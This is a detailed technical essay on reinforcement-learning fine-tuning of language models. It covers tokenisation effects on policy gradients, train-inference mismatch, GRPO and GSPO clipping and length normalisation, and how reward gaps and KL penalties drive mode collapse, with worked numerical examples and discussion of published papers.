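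The first premise still holds, because all token sequences for a text earn the same reward, so summing p × r over sequences gives the same J as summing over texts. But a rollout reinforces only the sequence that the model sampled. If "tongue", "less" earns a positive advantage, the update doesn't directly raise the probability of "tong", "uel", "ess". Under the natural gradient, both probabilities rise at the same proportional rate in expectation, so their ratio stays the same. Under the ordinary gradient, or through chance in sampling, one sequence can become more likely relative to the other, as can happen with any two equally rewarded outputs.

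Moving probability between two token sequences that encode the same text doesn't change the distribution over texts. It still affects the KL penalty, because the training program computes the penalty from the probabilities of token sequences. A model could therefore use up some of its allowed divergence from the reference model without changing what it writes.

Chatzi and colleagues propose a sampling method that avoids the problem by excluding, at each step, every token that would make the sequence non-standard and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. They prove that, under mild conditions, this brings the distribution of token sequences closer to the one in the training data, though the same isn't guaranteed for the distribution of texts. In reinforcement learning, the method would be a form of truncation, so the trainer would have to apply the same exclusions when it computes log p(s).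 Otherwise, the rollouts would not come from the distribution it updates.

### Tokens that change between sampling and training

A more serious problem arises if the software stores a rollout as text and later converts it back into tokens. This used to happen often when training agents, models that call tools such as a search engine or a command line over many turns. Most agent programs reach the model through an interface that traditionally returned only text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post by the developers of a widely used program for running language models, gives an example in which the model writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", but the tokeniser later splits it into "HAV" and "ING". The trainer then updates the probabilities of tokens that the model never sampled.

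The trainer multiplies A(s) by ∇log p(s*), where s* is the standard token sequence for the text of s. The average of ∇log p(s) over rollouts is zero, but the average of ∇log p(s*) generally isn't, so subtracting a baseline can change the expected update. The trainer can also lower the probability of the wrong sequence. If the model writes "tongue", "less" in a wrong answer, the trainer lowers the probability of the standard sequence "tong", "uel", "ess" instead, and the sequence that the model sampled may even become more likely.

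Re-encoding can also change the text itself. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), on the Miles training framework, describes a tool call that the model writes without spaces after commas and colons. The software parses the call into a data object and later writes it back with spaces, which produces different tokens. vLLM adds that some parsers silently repair formatting errors, so training never penalises the model for making them. Some chat templates, which turn a list of messages into a prompt, also delete the model's earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives. The trainer may then score a token in a different context from the one in which the model produced it.

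Token-level importance weights can't correct this kind of error, because the tokens or their contexts differ between sampling and training. If the trainer computes both probabilities from the re-encoded text, the ratio starts at exactly 1, which hides the mismatch.

The remedy is to keep the original tokens. vLLM's interface can now return them along with the text, and Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* gives the rule "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". Miles keeps a running list of tokens for each task and tokenises only new messages, such as a tool's reply, so it can train on a whole task as one sequence. LMSYS estimates that, for coding tasks with 30 to 50 turns, this takes about a tenth of the computation of training on each turn as a separate example.

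Documentation from several developers treats re-encoding as a practical concern, and NVIDIA's *openai compatible http server on policy correction* lists it as one of three causes of mismatched probabilities. It is less clear how much re-encoding harms a typical run. vLLM's post links it to unstable training but describes the mechanism only as a possibility.

### Do the rollouts really come from p?

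The third premise can fail even when the tokens are right. Developers normally generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Yao, Liu and colleagues found that two such programs can give noticeably different token probabilities with the same parameters. For some tokens, one program computed a probability of 1 and the other 0. Training that looks on-policy is then slightly off-policy, even at T = 1 and without truncation.

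In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. They deliberately enlarged the mismatch between rollouts and training by generating the rollouts at lower numerical precision. When they corrected for the mismatch with importance weights, the basic policy-gradient algorithm was the most stable of the on-policy versions they tested. Without the correction, training quickly collapsed and entropy dropped sharply. A numerical fault unrelated to the reward can therefore cause entropy to fall.

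The mismatch can be avoided. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a training run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the training and inference programs' numbers agreed to the last bit.

Reusing a batch for several update steps also makes the policy differ from the one that generated the rollouts. The exact correction multiplies each rollout's contribution by the ratio of the new p(s) to the old one. This ratio is a product over all tokens and can vary enormously, so PPO and GRPO weight each token by its own ratio instead. Zheng and colleagues show that this is justified when each token's ratio is close to 1. If each ratio is 1 + δ, with δ small, the product is approximately 1 plus the sum of the δs, and this approximation has the same gradient as the token-level objective. The token-level gradient equals the true gradient of J when the policy and the rollout distribution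 coincide, as *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also states.

The approximation gets worse as outputs get longer. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the exact ratio is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2. If each becomes 1% more likely, the exact ratio is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. Tokenisation also affects the approximation, because splitting the same text into more tokens changes the δs and their sum, even if p(s) changes by the same amount.

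### Clipping by token or by output

The clipping rule in PPO and GRPO depends on tokenisation more directly. Suppose training has made a word 1.3 times as likely, and the rule ignores further increases once a token's probability has risen by more than a factor of 1.2. If the word is one token, clipping sets its gradient to zero. If the word is two tokens, each about 1.14 times as likely as before, neither has reached the limit and both continue to be updated. Fontana and colleagues prove that AdamW can push a token's probability further even after clipping has set its gradient to zero, because the optimiser carries momentum from earlier steps.

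Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed an alternative called GSPO, which weights and clips complete outputs. It follows the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". They argue that GRPO misuses importance weights, which correct a distribution only on average over many samples. GRPO has just one sampled token from each next-token distribution, so in their view its weights mostly add noise that builds up over long outputs.

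The problem was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their components, called experts, for each token. In one 48-layer model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts activated for the same rollout, which made the token ratios fluctuate widely. GSPO trained these models stably and faster than GRPO did, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

The two papers share a lead author and several other members of Alibaba's Qwen team, but they disagree about token-level weights. The GSPO paper, from July 2025, calls GRPO's objective ill-posed, while the December paper treats token-level weighting as a sound approximation as long as the policy stays close to the one that generated the rollouts. An experiment in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also casts doubt on the GSPO paper's explanation. GSPO's learning curves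 mostly overlapped with those of a version that kept the whole-output clipping but dropped the importance weights. The test was preliminary and used one model and one dataset, but it suggests that GSPO's advantage comes from how it clips.

GSPO's update still depends on the tokeniser. To keep the ratio for long outputs within a manageable range, GSPO takes the n-th root of the whole-output ratio, where n is the number of tokens. In the published experiments, the upper limit on this root was 1.0004, which a 1,000-token output reaches when it has become 1.49 times as likely. If another tokeniser cut the same text into 2,000 tokens, the text could become 2.23 times as likely before clipping began.

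### Dividing by length

Standard GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, n, so the update uses A(s)/n instead of A(s). Each token in a correct 50-token answer then gets four times the weight of each token in an equally good 200-token answer. The update therefore depends directly on tokenisation, and unlike the distortion in the earlier example, this dependence remains under the natural gradient.

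Suppose that, of the three outputs, a is one token long and b and c are two tokens each, and that a and b receive a reward of 1 and c receives 0. The advantages are +1/3, +1/3 and −2/3. Without division by length, the natural gradient raises the log-probabilities of a and b equally. Dividing by length changes the effective advantages to +1/3, +1/6 and −1/3. Subtracting their average, 1/18, gives the changes in log-probability.

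| Natural gradient, a and b rewarded | a (one token) | b (two tokens) | c (two tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain update | +0.333 | +0.333 | −0.667 |
| Divided by length | +0.278 | +0.111 | −0.389 |

Output a now gains two and a half times as fast as b for the same reward. Low-temperature sampling had the opposite effect in this example, since it favoured b and c because they share a token. Dividing by length also penalises longer wrong answers less, because it spreads their penalty over more tokens. If only b earned a reward, a would fall by 0.278 and c by 0.111.

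Zheng and colleagues tested division by length in their December experiments. Training remained stable, but the model scored lower on competition mathematics than with the plain update. They attribute the lower score to the length-weighted update no longer approximating the gradient of J.

Dividing by length also affects how a model begins its answers. Suppose every rollout for a prompt starts with the same phrase. These rollouts provide no evidence about whether the phrase helps, since there is nothing to compare it with. With equal weights, the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the pushes on the shared tokens cancel and the update leaves the phrase alone. Fontana and colleagues prove that this cancellation fails when the weights depend on length. For example, if a correct rollout has 100 tokens and an advantage of +0.5, and a wrong one has 200 tokens and an advantage of −0.5, the net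 push on each shared token is 0.5/100 − 0.5/200 = +0.0025. Training then makes the phrase more likely, even though the correct and wrong rollouts both began with it.

Whether the phrase becomes more or less likely depends on the relative lengths of correct and wrong answers. If correct answers were longer, it would become less likely. But Fontana and colleagues cite earlier work which found that correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones under this kind of training. Where that holds, dividing by length tends to reinforce whatever opening the model already uses most. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this effect by weighting all tokens in a group equally.

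## How small differences in reward sharpen the output distribution

A single policy-gradient step changes a model very little, but training takes many steps, and a small advantage compounds. Under the natural gradient, where each step changes log p(s) in proportion to the advantage, very small steps give a growth law:

d log p(s) / dt = r(s) − J.

Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The average J rises during training, but at any moment it is the same for every output, so it drops out of a comparison between two of them. The solution is

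p_t(s) = p₀(s) exp(r(s) t) / Z_t,

where p₀(s) is the probability at the start and Z_t rescales the total to 1. The odds between two outputs therefore grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards.

### Two styles whose rewards differ by 0.02

Suppose a model initially answers a prompt in each of two styles half of the time, and the first style earns a reward of 0.52 and the second 0.50. The odds in favour of the first style are exp(0.02 t), so they reach 100 to 1 when t = ln(100)/0.02, or about 230.

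| Training time t | Odds | Share of the favoured style | Average reward J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.510 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.515 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.518 |
| 230 | 100 | 99% | 0.520 |
| 345 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.520 |

One style has almost disappeared, but the average reward has risen by only 0.01, which a developer could easily miss on a noisy reward curve.

In RLHF, a reward gap of 0.02 means labellers would choose the favoured style 50.5% of the time. The growth law is the same whether the gap reflects real quality, a reward model that slightly overrates long answers, or labellers' preference for familiar text. If nothing stops it, any steady preference for a length or style leads the model to use that length or style almost exclusively.

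The algorithm affects how long this takes but not the end point. With an ordinary gradient and one logit per style, the log-odds grow at 2p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the favoured style's share. Growth slows as p approaches 1, and at the same learning rate the odds don't reach 100 to 1 until t ≈ 2,730.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can greatly speed up sharpening. If only style affects the reward, the standard deviation at the start is 0.01, so the two styles get advantages of +1 and −1. A gap of 0.2 or 0.002 would give the same advantages. With large groups of rollouts and the natural gradient, the odds then reach 100 to 1 at t ≈ 1.4. Rewards usually vary for other reasons too. If the overall standard deviation is 0.5, the division only doubles the gap, and the odds reach 100 to 1 at t ≈ 115.

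A style normally covers many outputs with different rewards, so the style with the higher average reward doesn't always end up with the larger share. Suppose every output in style A has a reward of 0.52, while half of those in style B have 0.60 and half have 0.40. A has the higher average, and its share grows at first, from 50% to 50.5%. But the outputs in B with reward 0.60 grow faster than any in A, and by t = 50 A's share has fallen to 3.5%.

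### Where the KL penalty stops the growth

With a KL penalty, the objective is J − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref). An output's reward now counts as

r(s) − β log[p(s)/p_ref(s)],

which falls as the output becomes more common than it was in the reference model. At the optimum this quantity is the same for every output, since otherwise moving some probability from a lower one to a higher one would improve the objective. Solving for p(s) gives

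p*(s) = p_ref(s) exp(r(s)/β) / Z.

If training starts from the reference model, this is the growth law's solution at t = 1/β. A penalty of β = 0.02 therefore leads to the distribution that unpenalized training passes through at t = 50. If the reference model splits evenly between the two styles, the optimum is as follows.

| β | Factor by which a 0.02 gap multiplies the odds | Share of the favoured style |
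|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.02 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.005 | 55 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 490 million | about 100% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β, the KL penalty coefficient. At that value, if two outputs are equally probable under the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Only the ratio of the gap to β matters, so a β that preserves variety at one reward scale can eliminate it at another.

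The strength of the penalty, β, also determines whether the optimum favours a common, adequate output or a rare, better one. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the common output has a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%, and the rare one has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of about 0.26%. The optimum favours the common output when β is above 0.132 and the rare one when it is below.

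If two outputs earn equal rewards, exp(r/β) is the same for both and cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. That ratio stays as it was in the reference model at every value of β. Loosening the penalty therefore doesn't make a correct but unusual solution more likely relative to a correct and common one.

### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) adds a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to its objectives and presents them as a safeguard against mode collapse. The formula for the optimum supports a limited version of this claim. Because exp(r/β) is never zero, every output that the reference model could produce keeps some probability. This assumes finite rewards, a reference model that gives every output non-zero probability (as a softmax does without truncation), and training that reaches the optimum. Even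 then, an output's probability can be so small, for example 10⁻⁴³, that it will not be sampled in practice.

A small difference in reward can nearly eliminate an answer that a large minority prefers. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer answer *a* and 40% prefer *b*. In a reward model that fits these choices exactly, the reward for *a* exceeds the reward for *b* by ln(60/40), or about 0.405. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and the KL coefficient β is 1, the optimal policy produces them in the same 60:40 ratio. At β = 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and *b* appears less than 2% of the time. This effect, known as preference collapse, occurs even though the reward model represents the minority's preference accurately.

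Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1 would restore the match in theory, because the optimum is then proportional to exp(r(s)), regardless of the reference model's probabilities. But this also removes the KL penalty's bias towards fluent text. Incoherent texts vastly outnumber sensible ones, so together they could get most of the probability even if each has a low reward.

It's also unclear whether a model should match the labellers' split. If the 60:40 split reflects two groups of users, always giving answer a satisfies 60% of them, whereas sampling in proportion to the split satisfies 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% on average. Collapse therefore gives higher average satisfaction when each user gets a single answer. The only users worse off are the 40%, who never get the answer they prefer, and anyone who asks several times hoping for alternatives.

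GX-Chen and colleagues conclude more generally that, with common settings, the optimum itself lacks variety, so better optimisation cannot fix the problem. By variety they mean that all high-reward outputs have high probability. The optimum lacks this variety if rewards differ and β is small, or if rewards are equal but the reference model strongly favours one output.

In one test of the equal-reward case, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already preferred. At the theoretical optimum, the ratio of "2" to "1" would have stayed the same as in the base model, so the optimum doesn't explain the loss of "2" unless the base model hardly ever wrote it. One possible explanation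 is that chance and feedback during training let one of several equally rewarded outputs take over.

Their remedy, MARA, raises the reward of good but unusual outputs by exactly enough to make all good outputs equally likely at the optimum. For an output s whose reward is above a threshold, the new reward is

r(z) + β [log p_ref(z) − log p_ref(s)],

where z is the good output in the batch that the reference model finds most likely. Many of the runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 almost equally often.

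The differences were smaller in open-ended chat. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward model and counted functionally distinct answers. The base model averaged 4.01, GRPO 3.96 and two versions of MARA 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25. GRPO therefore lost almost no diversity by this count, but its score on a measure based on meaning fell from the base model's 0.220 to 0.193, and MARA did not improve on that.

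### Is the direction of the KL divergence to blame?

Maximising reward with the usual penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL, KL(p ‖ p*), which measures the divergence of the policy p from the optimum p*. The reverse KL heavily penalises a policy for producing outputs that p* makes very unlikely, but only mildly for omitting outputs that p* makes likely. The forward KL, KL(p* ‖ p), penalises such omissions heavily. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) both attribute the loss of diversity to the use of the reverse KL.

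Li and colleagues argue that without an entropy bonus, the target is a single point at the highest-reward output, which is true only if there is one best output. If a hundred answers all earn the maximum reward, shrinking the entropy bonus to zero gives each an equal share of the probability.

Their experiments compared GRPO with a version that adds a term matching the policy to the rewards within each group of rollouts. On hard combinatorial problems such as route planning, the added term raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. They used a squared error for this term because the forward KL can produce very large gradients. The squared error also pushes equally rewarded rollouts towards equal length-adjusted likelihood. The improvement is consistent with their explanation, but it could come from this push, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence's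 direction.

GX-Chen and colleagues disagree with this diagnosis and attribute the problem to the shape of p*. When a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, minimizing the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing the forward KL spreads it across both. But a flexible model can fit both peaks, and then the same distribution minimizes both divergences.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that the model cannot represent the optimum. With the 1-or-0 rewards of RLVR and no penalty, every policy that is always correct scores 1, whether it produces one solution or a thousand, so the objective does not reward variety. With a penalty, as β approaches 0, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among its correct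 answers unchanged. If the model could represent this optimum, that would be a good reason to make β as small as possible.

The problem arises when no setting of the network's parameters gives the filtered model. Training can then produce only imperfect policies, and when β is small, accuracy almost entirely determines which one it produces. Dymetman gives an example with three correct outputs and two wrong ones.

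| | Correct 1 | Correct 2 | Correct 3 | Wrong (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Varied policy | 0.186 | 0.409 | 0.335 | 0.07 |
| Narrow policy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The varied policy is very close to the filtered model but makes more mistakes. The varied policy's KL divergence from the base model is 0.44 and the narrow policy's is 1.22, a difference of 0.78. The narrow policy is more accurate by 0.05, which outweighs its larger KL penalty when β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. A developer who weakens the penalty below that value to get closer to the filtered model gets the narrow policy instead.

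So the dispute depends on how well a language model can fit its target. A network with billions of parameters can very probably represent the right proportions for one prompt with two valid answers, but it may not be able to fit them for thousands of prompts at once after a limited number of updates. Dymetman supports his argument with a toy model that generates text token by token, which shows that the mechanism can occur but not how often it does in large models.

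*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes mode collapse to the reward-maximising objective and treats the penalty as a counterweight that developers have to tune. This fits the growth law, in which the reward gap makes the odds grow and the penalty changes where they stop.

### Controlled training from scratch

An output's starting probability is a multiplying factor in both the growth law and the KL-penalised optimum. If real training behaves like this, the base model's output probabilities should largely determine what reinforcement learning produces. This is difficult to check with commercial models because their training data is secret.

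Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, solved this by training their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included solved problems in recognisable formats. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are program code in two different styles, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. They then applied RLVR, using PPO on school-level word problems from GSM8K, and tracked which format the models used.

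A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose most during the same period. The most common answer among 64 samples was correct about 5% more often, but pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 samples is correct, declined towards the end. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some answers in ordinary language and kept pass@64 stable, with similar accuracy on single answers.

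The winning format was usually the most accurate one at the start, but not always.

| Model and mixture | Situation before RL | Format after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 150M, TinyGSM and 4 passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150M, TinyGSM and 8 passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1, with lower final accuracy |
| 1B, all three collections | Ordinary language rarest, TinyGSM more accurate | Ordinary language |

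A reward of only 1 or 0 can still favour one format if the model is more accurate in it. If a model is right 30% of the time in one format and 25% in another, their average rewards differ by 0.05. If it also chooses its format in much the same way for every problem, it is like the model with two styles, and the more accurate format should come to dominate its outputs.

If training only removed wrong answers on each problem separately, the effect would be much weaker. On a problem that both formats sometimes solve, the KL-penalised optimum keeps their correct answers in the original ratio. TinyGSM starts with a 28% share and OpenMathInstruct1 with 62%, so TinyGSM would need to be about 220 times as accurate to supply 99% of the correct answers. The near-total shift to TinyGSM therefore suggests that the network learned to use that format across problems in general.

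Initial accuracy alone doesn't account for the other two rows of the table. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models favour ordinary language because they have more capacity to answer correctly in it. This explanation resembles the example in which style B wins despite a lower average, since a format's accuracy can improve during training. But it doesn't explain why doubling the OpenMathInstruct1 data made a small model converge on the worse format, which the researchers consider a training failure.

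A model trained on TinyGSM alone used both single and double quotation marks around the descriptions in its code, but during reinforcement learning it came to use only one kind. This change is hard to attribute to reward, because both kinds work equally well in a program.

### Comparing the models token by token

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of trained and base models at every position in answers written by the trained model. Their main experiments used two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one from SimpleRL, a training set-up based on GRPO, and one from DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. On competition problems from AIME 2024, the distributions were nearly identical at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

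To test whether the few changed positions mattered, the researchers had the base model generate the answer except where the two models' distributions differed by more than a threshold. At those positions, the trained model chose the token. They also swapped the models' roles.

| Writing model | Tokens replaced, on average | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with SimpleRL choices | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
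| SimpleRL, with base choices | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base, with DAPO choices | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO, with base choices | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

A small share of tokens thus accounts for essentially all of the improvement. Where the distributions differed clearly, the trained model's top-ranked token was usually also plausible under the base model. It was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. Only about 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%.

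Meng and colleagues conclude that training mostly selects among existing options, though they add that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still be important. Their evidence for selection is strong at the level of tokens and weaker for complete outputs. If an answer depends on 38 choices and the base model would make each with probability 0.3, it makes all of them with probability 0.3³⁸, or about 10⁻²⁰. A model can reach an answer that the base model would practically never write by choosing a plausible token every time. (Many different answers solve the same problem, so the base model's chance of success is much higher than this.)

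### The dispute over pass@k

A more direct test is to let the base model try many times. If it solves a problem with probability q per attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared the pass@k of base models and their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, using several model families and algorithms. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models scored higher at large k. The paper concludes that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models' outputs. It also found that distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, could add new reasoning patterns.

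An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves each problem 10% of the time, while the trained model solves one 80% of the time and can no longer solve the other.

| Samples k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

Crossing curves are therefore good evidence that training has made some problems harder for the model to solve. They are weaker evidence about reasoning, because lucky guesses also count as correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of 64% on every problem. Checking the solution steps as well as the final answers would remove this objection.

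Several later papers argue that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen the output distribution. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used an artificial task in which a model rewrites strings of symbols by rules, so the researchers knew the pretraining distribution and could check every step. Pretraining taught the basic rewrites. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then produced a model that solved new problems the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more samples. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own successful outputs, improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

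*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to the 2025 paper and argues that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of training problems, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base. *SAGE* (2026) changes the reference distribution in the KL penalty to encourage exploration, and reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@k on difficult mathematics. By contrast, *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* presents a mathematical model in which pretraining discovers possible reasoning steps and later training reweights the paths through them. The model clarifies how reweighting works, but it assumes that later training only reweights existing paths, so it can't settle whether real training is limited in this way.

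Zhao and colleagues' results support both sides. Their small model's pass@64 fell somewhat on GSM8K, the kind of problem it had trained on. But training on GSM8K raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the harder MATH-500 test from 33.4% to 43.8%. Pass@64 also improved on recent AIME problems, while pass@1 hardly changed.

The growth law may explain why the answer varies. It can only multiply probabilities, but a softmax never assigns exactly zero, so multiplication can turn a one-in-a-million output into a common one. If that output earns 1 and everything else earns 0, its probability reaches 50% at t ≈ 14. In practice, the algorithm has to sample the output before it can reinforce it. With 16 rollouts on each of ten visits to a problem, the chance of sampling a one-in-a-million solution at least once is 0.016%. Training on easier problems can get around this if it strengthens skills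 that the hard problem also needs, since that may make the solution likely enough to appear in a rollout.

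## Why one of several equally rewarded outputs can take over

A model can lose variety even when its outputs earn equal rewards. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave a model the same reward for writing 1 or 2, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer. Two mechanisms can produce this result. One is chance, because training reinforces whichever outputs the model happens to sample. The other is a steady drift towards the correct output that is already more common, and this drift remains even after averaging over every possible sample.

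### Chance in sampling

Suppose a model has two possible outputs, each with its own logit and a probability of 50%, and both always earn a reward of 1. Training uses one rollout per step, a learning rate of 1 and no baseline. If the model samples the first output, the gradient of its log-probability is +0.5 for its own logit and −0.5 for the other. The update moves the logits apart by 1, which gives odds of e to 1, or probabilities of about 73% and 27%. Sampling the second output would have reversed these probabilities, so a single random draw can shift the policy substantially toward either output even though their rewards are equal.

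The log-odds of the first output, which has probability p, rise by 2(1 − p) when the model writes it and fall by 2p when the model writes the other. The expected change is zero, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no preferred direction. This walk can still look like collapse, because at odds of 1,000 to 1 the model writes the rarer output only about once in 1,000 rollouts. The policy can therefore stay near one extreme for thousands of steps, though it never settles there permanently.

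An exact baseline removes this noise. Here J = 1, so every advantage is zero and nothing changes. GRPO also gives zero advantages whenever all rollouts in a group earn the same reward. PPO's learned baseline is only approximate. If it predicts 0.9, the advantage is +0.1 and one draw shifts the shares to 52.5% and 47.5%. If it predicts 1.1, the advantage is −0.1 and the sampled output loses the same amount instead.

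When the model also writes wrong answers, even an exact baseline leaves some noise in how much each kind of correct answer is reinforced. At J = 0.8, each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.2, so if a group happens to contain four algebraic solutions and no geometric one, the update reinforces only the algebraic approach. Smaller steps or more rollouts per step reduce this noise for a given amount of training.

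### The comparison with Pólya's urn

Pólya's urn is a standard model of how early luck reinforces itself. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. At each turn, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so drawing a colour makes it more likely to be drawn again.

In the classical urn, each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total, so the share of red balls settles to a final value, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One colour ends up with more than 99% in only 2% of cases. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states that one colour dominates with positive probability and that GRPO has "identical rich-get-richer dynamics". The first statement is true if dominating means having a clear majority, but the urn doesn't explain why one answer should take nearly everything. The paper's version draws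 several balls at a time, which doesn't change this conclusion. For one colour's share to approach 100%, the feedback must be stronger, for example if the chance of drawing a colour grows with the square of its number of balls.

Unlike the urn's updates, policy-gradient steps don't shrink automatically as training goes on. The more common correct output can also gain on average while the model still makes mistakes, whereas the expected share of each colour in the urn never changes.

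### A drift towards the more common answer

Suppose a model has three possible outputs, each with its own logit. Two are correct, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and the third is wrong, with probability 0.2. If a correct output earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward J is 0.8, and both correct outputs have an advantage of 0.2. To exclude sampling noise, this example uses the exact baseline and the exact average over all rollouts.

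The ordinary gradient changes each logit at the rate p(s) × A(s), which is 0.12 for the first correct output and 0.04 for the second. Their log-odds equal the difference between their logits, so they grow at 0.08. For any two correct outputs, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the rate is

d log(p₁/p₂) / dt = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − J).

The more common output gains because the model samples it more often, and each sample raises its logit. Under the natural gradient, which measures steps by the change in the output distribution, each output's log-probability, log p(s), changes in proportion to its advantage alone. The two correct outputs have equal advantages, so the log-odds between them stay constant. Training removes the wrong output and leaves the correct ones with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which preserves their original ratio of 3 to 1.

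| J | Drift in log-odds, ordinary gradient | First output's share of correct answers, ordinary gradient | Training time, ordinary gradient | Training time, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.080 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.053 | 80% | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.008 | 91% | 57 | 3.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 97% | 530 | 5.5 |

As errors disappear, the advantage of a correct answer, 1 − J, shrinks, so the drift slows but never quite stops. Late in training, the odds grow roughly with the square root of training time, so making them ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much training. In this example, how likely the second answer remains depends largely on how long the developer keeps training on a problem that the model has almost solved.

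GRPO's division by the standard deviation prolongs the drift. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* that, with this division, the absolute advantages in a group average 2√(J(1 − J)), where J is the group's success rate. At 99% success, this average is 0.2, compared with 0.02 without the division. In the three-output example, the division doesn't change the shares at each value of J, but the policy reaches J = 0.999 at a training time of about 32 instead of 530.

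### Two claims that need qualifying

The forum reply about tokenisation also mentioned a tendency like Pólya's urn among similarly rewarded outputs, and suggested that training on advantages removes it to first order and leaves a smaller random walk. This is true if every output earns the same reward or if training uses the natural gradient. With the ordinary gradient and one logit per output, a first-order drift remains while the model still makes errors. This is the drift of 0.08, and using more rollouts doesn't reduce it.

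*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, argues on the contrary that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, regardless of exploration, entropy regularisation or the optimisation algorithm. Their theorem covers gradient ascent with one logit per outcome and gives p₁A₁ − p₂A₂ as the general form of the rate above.

The natural gradient is a counterexample, since it maximises the same objective but keeps equally rewarded outputs in their original ratio. The paper's own abstract states the natural-gradient rule, under which the log-odds between two outputs change in proportion to their difference in reward, which implies no drift when the rewards are equal.

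They also say in their discussion that a small lead is enough to start the feedback when rewards are equal. But if all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage and the rate in their theorem are zero, so the feedback needs at least one outcome with a lower reward.

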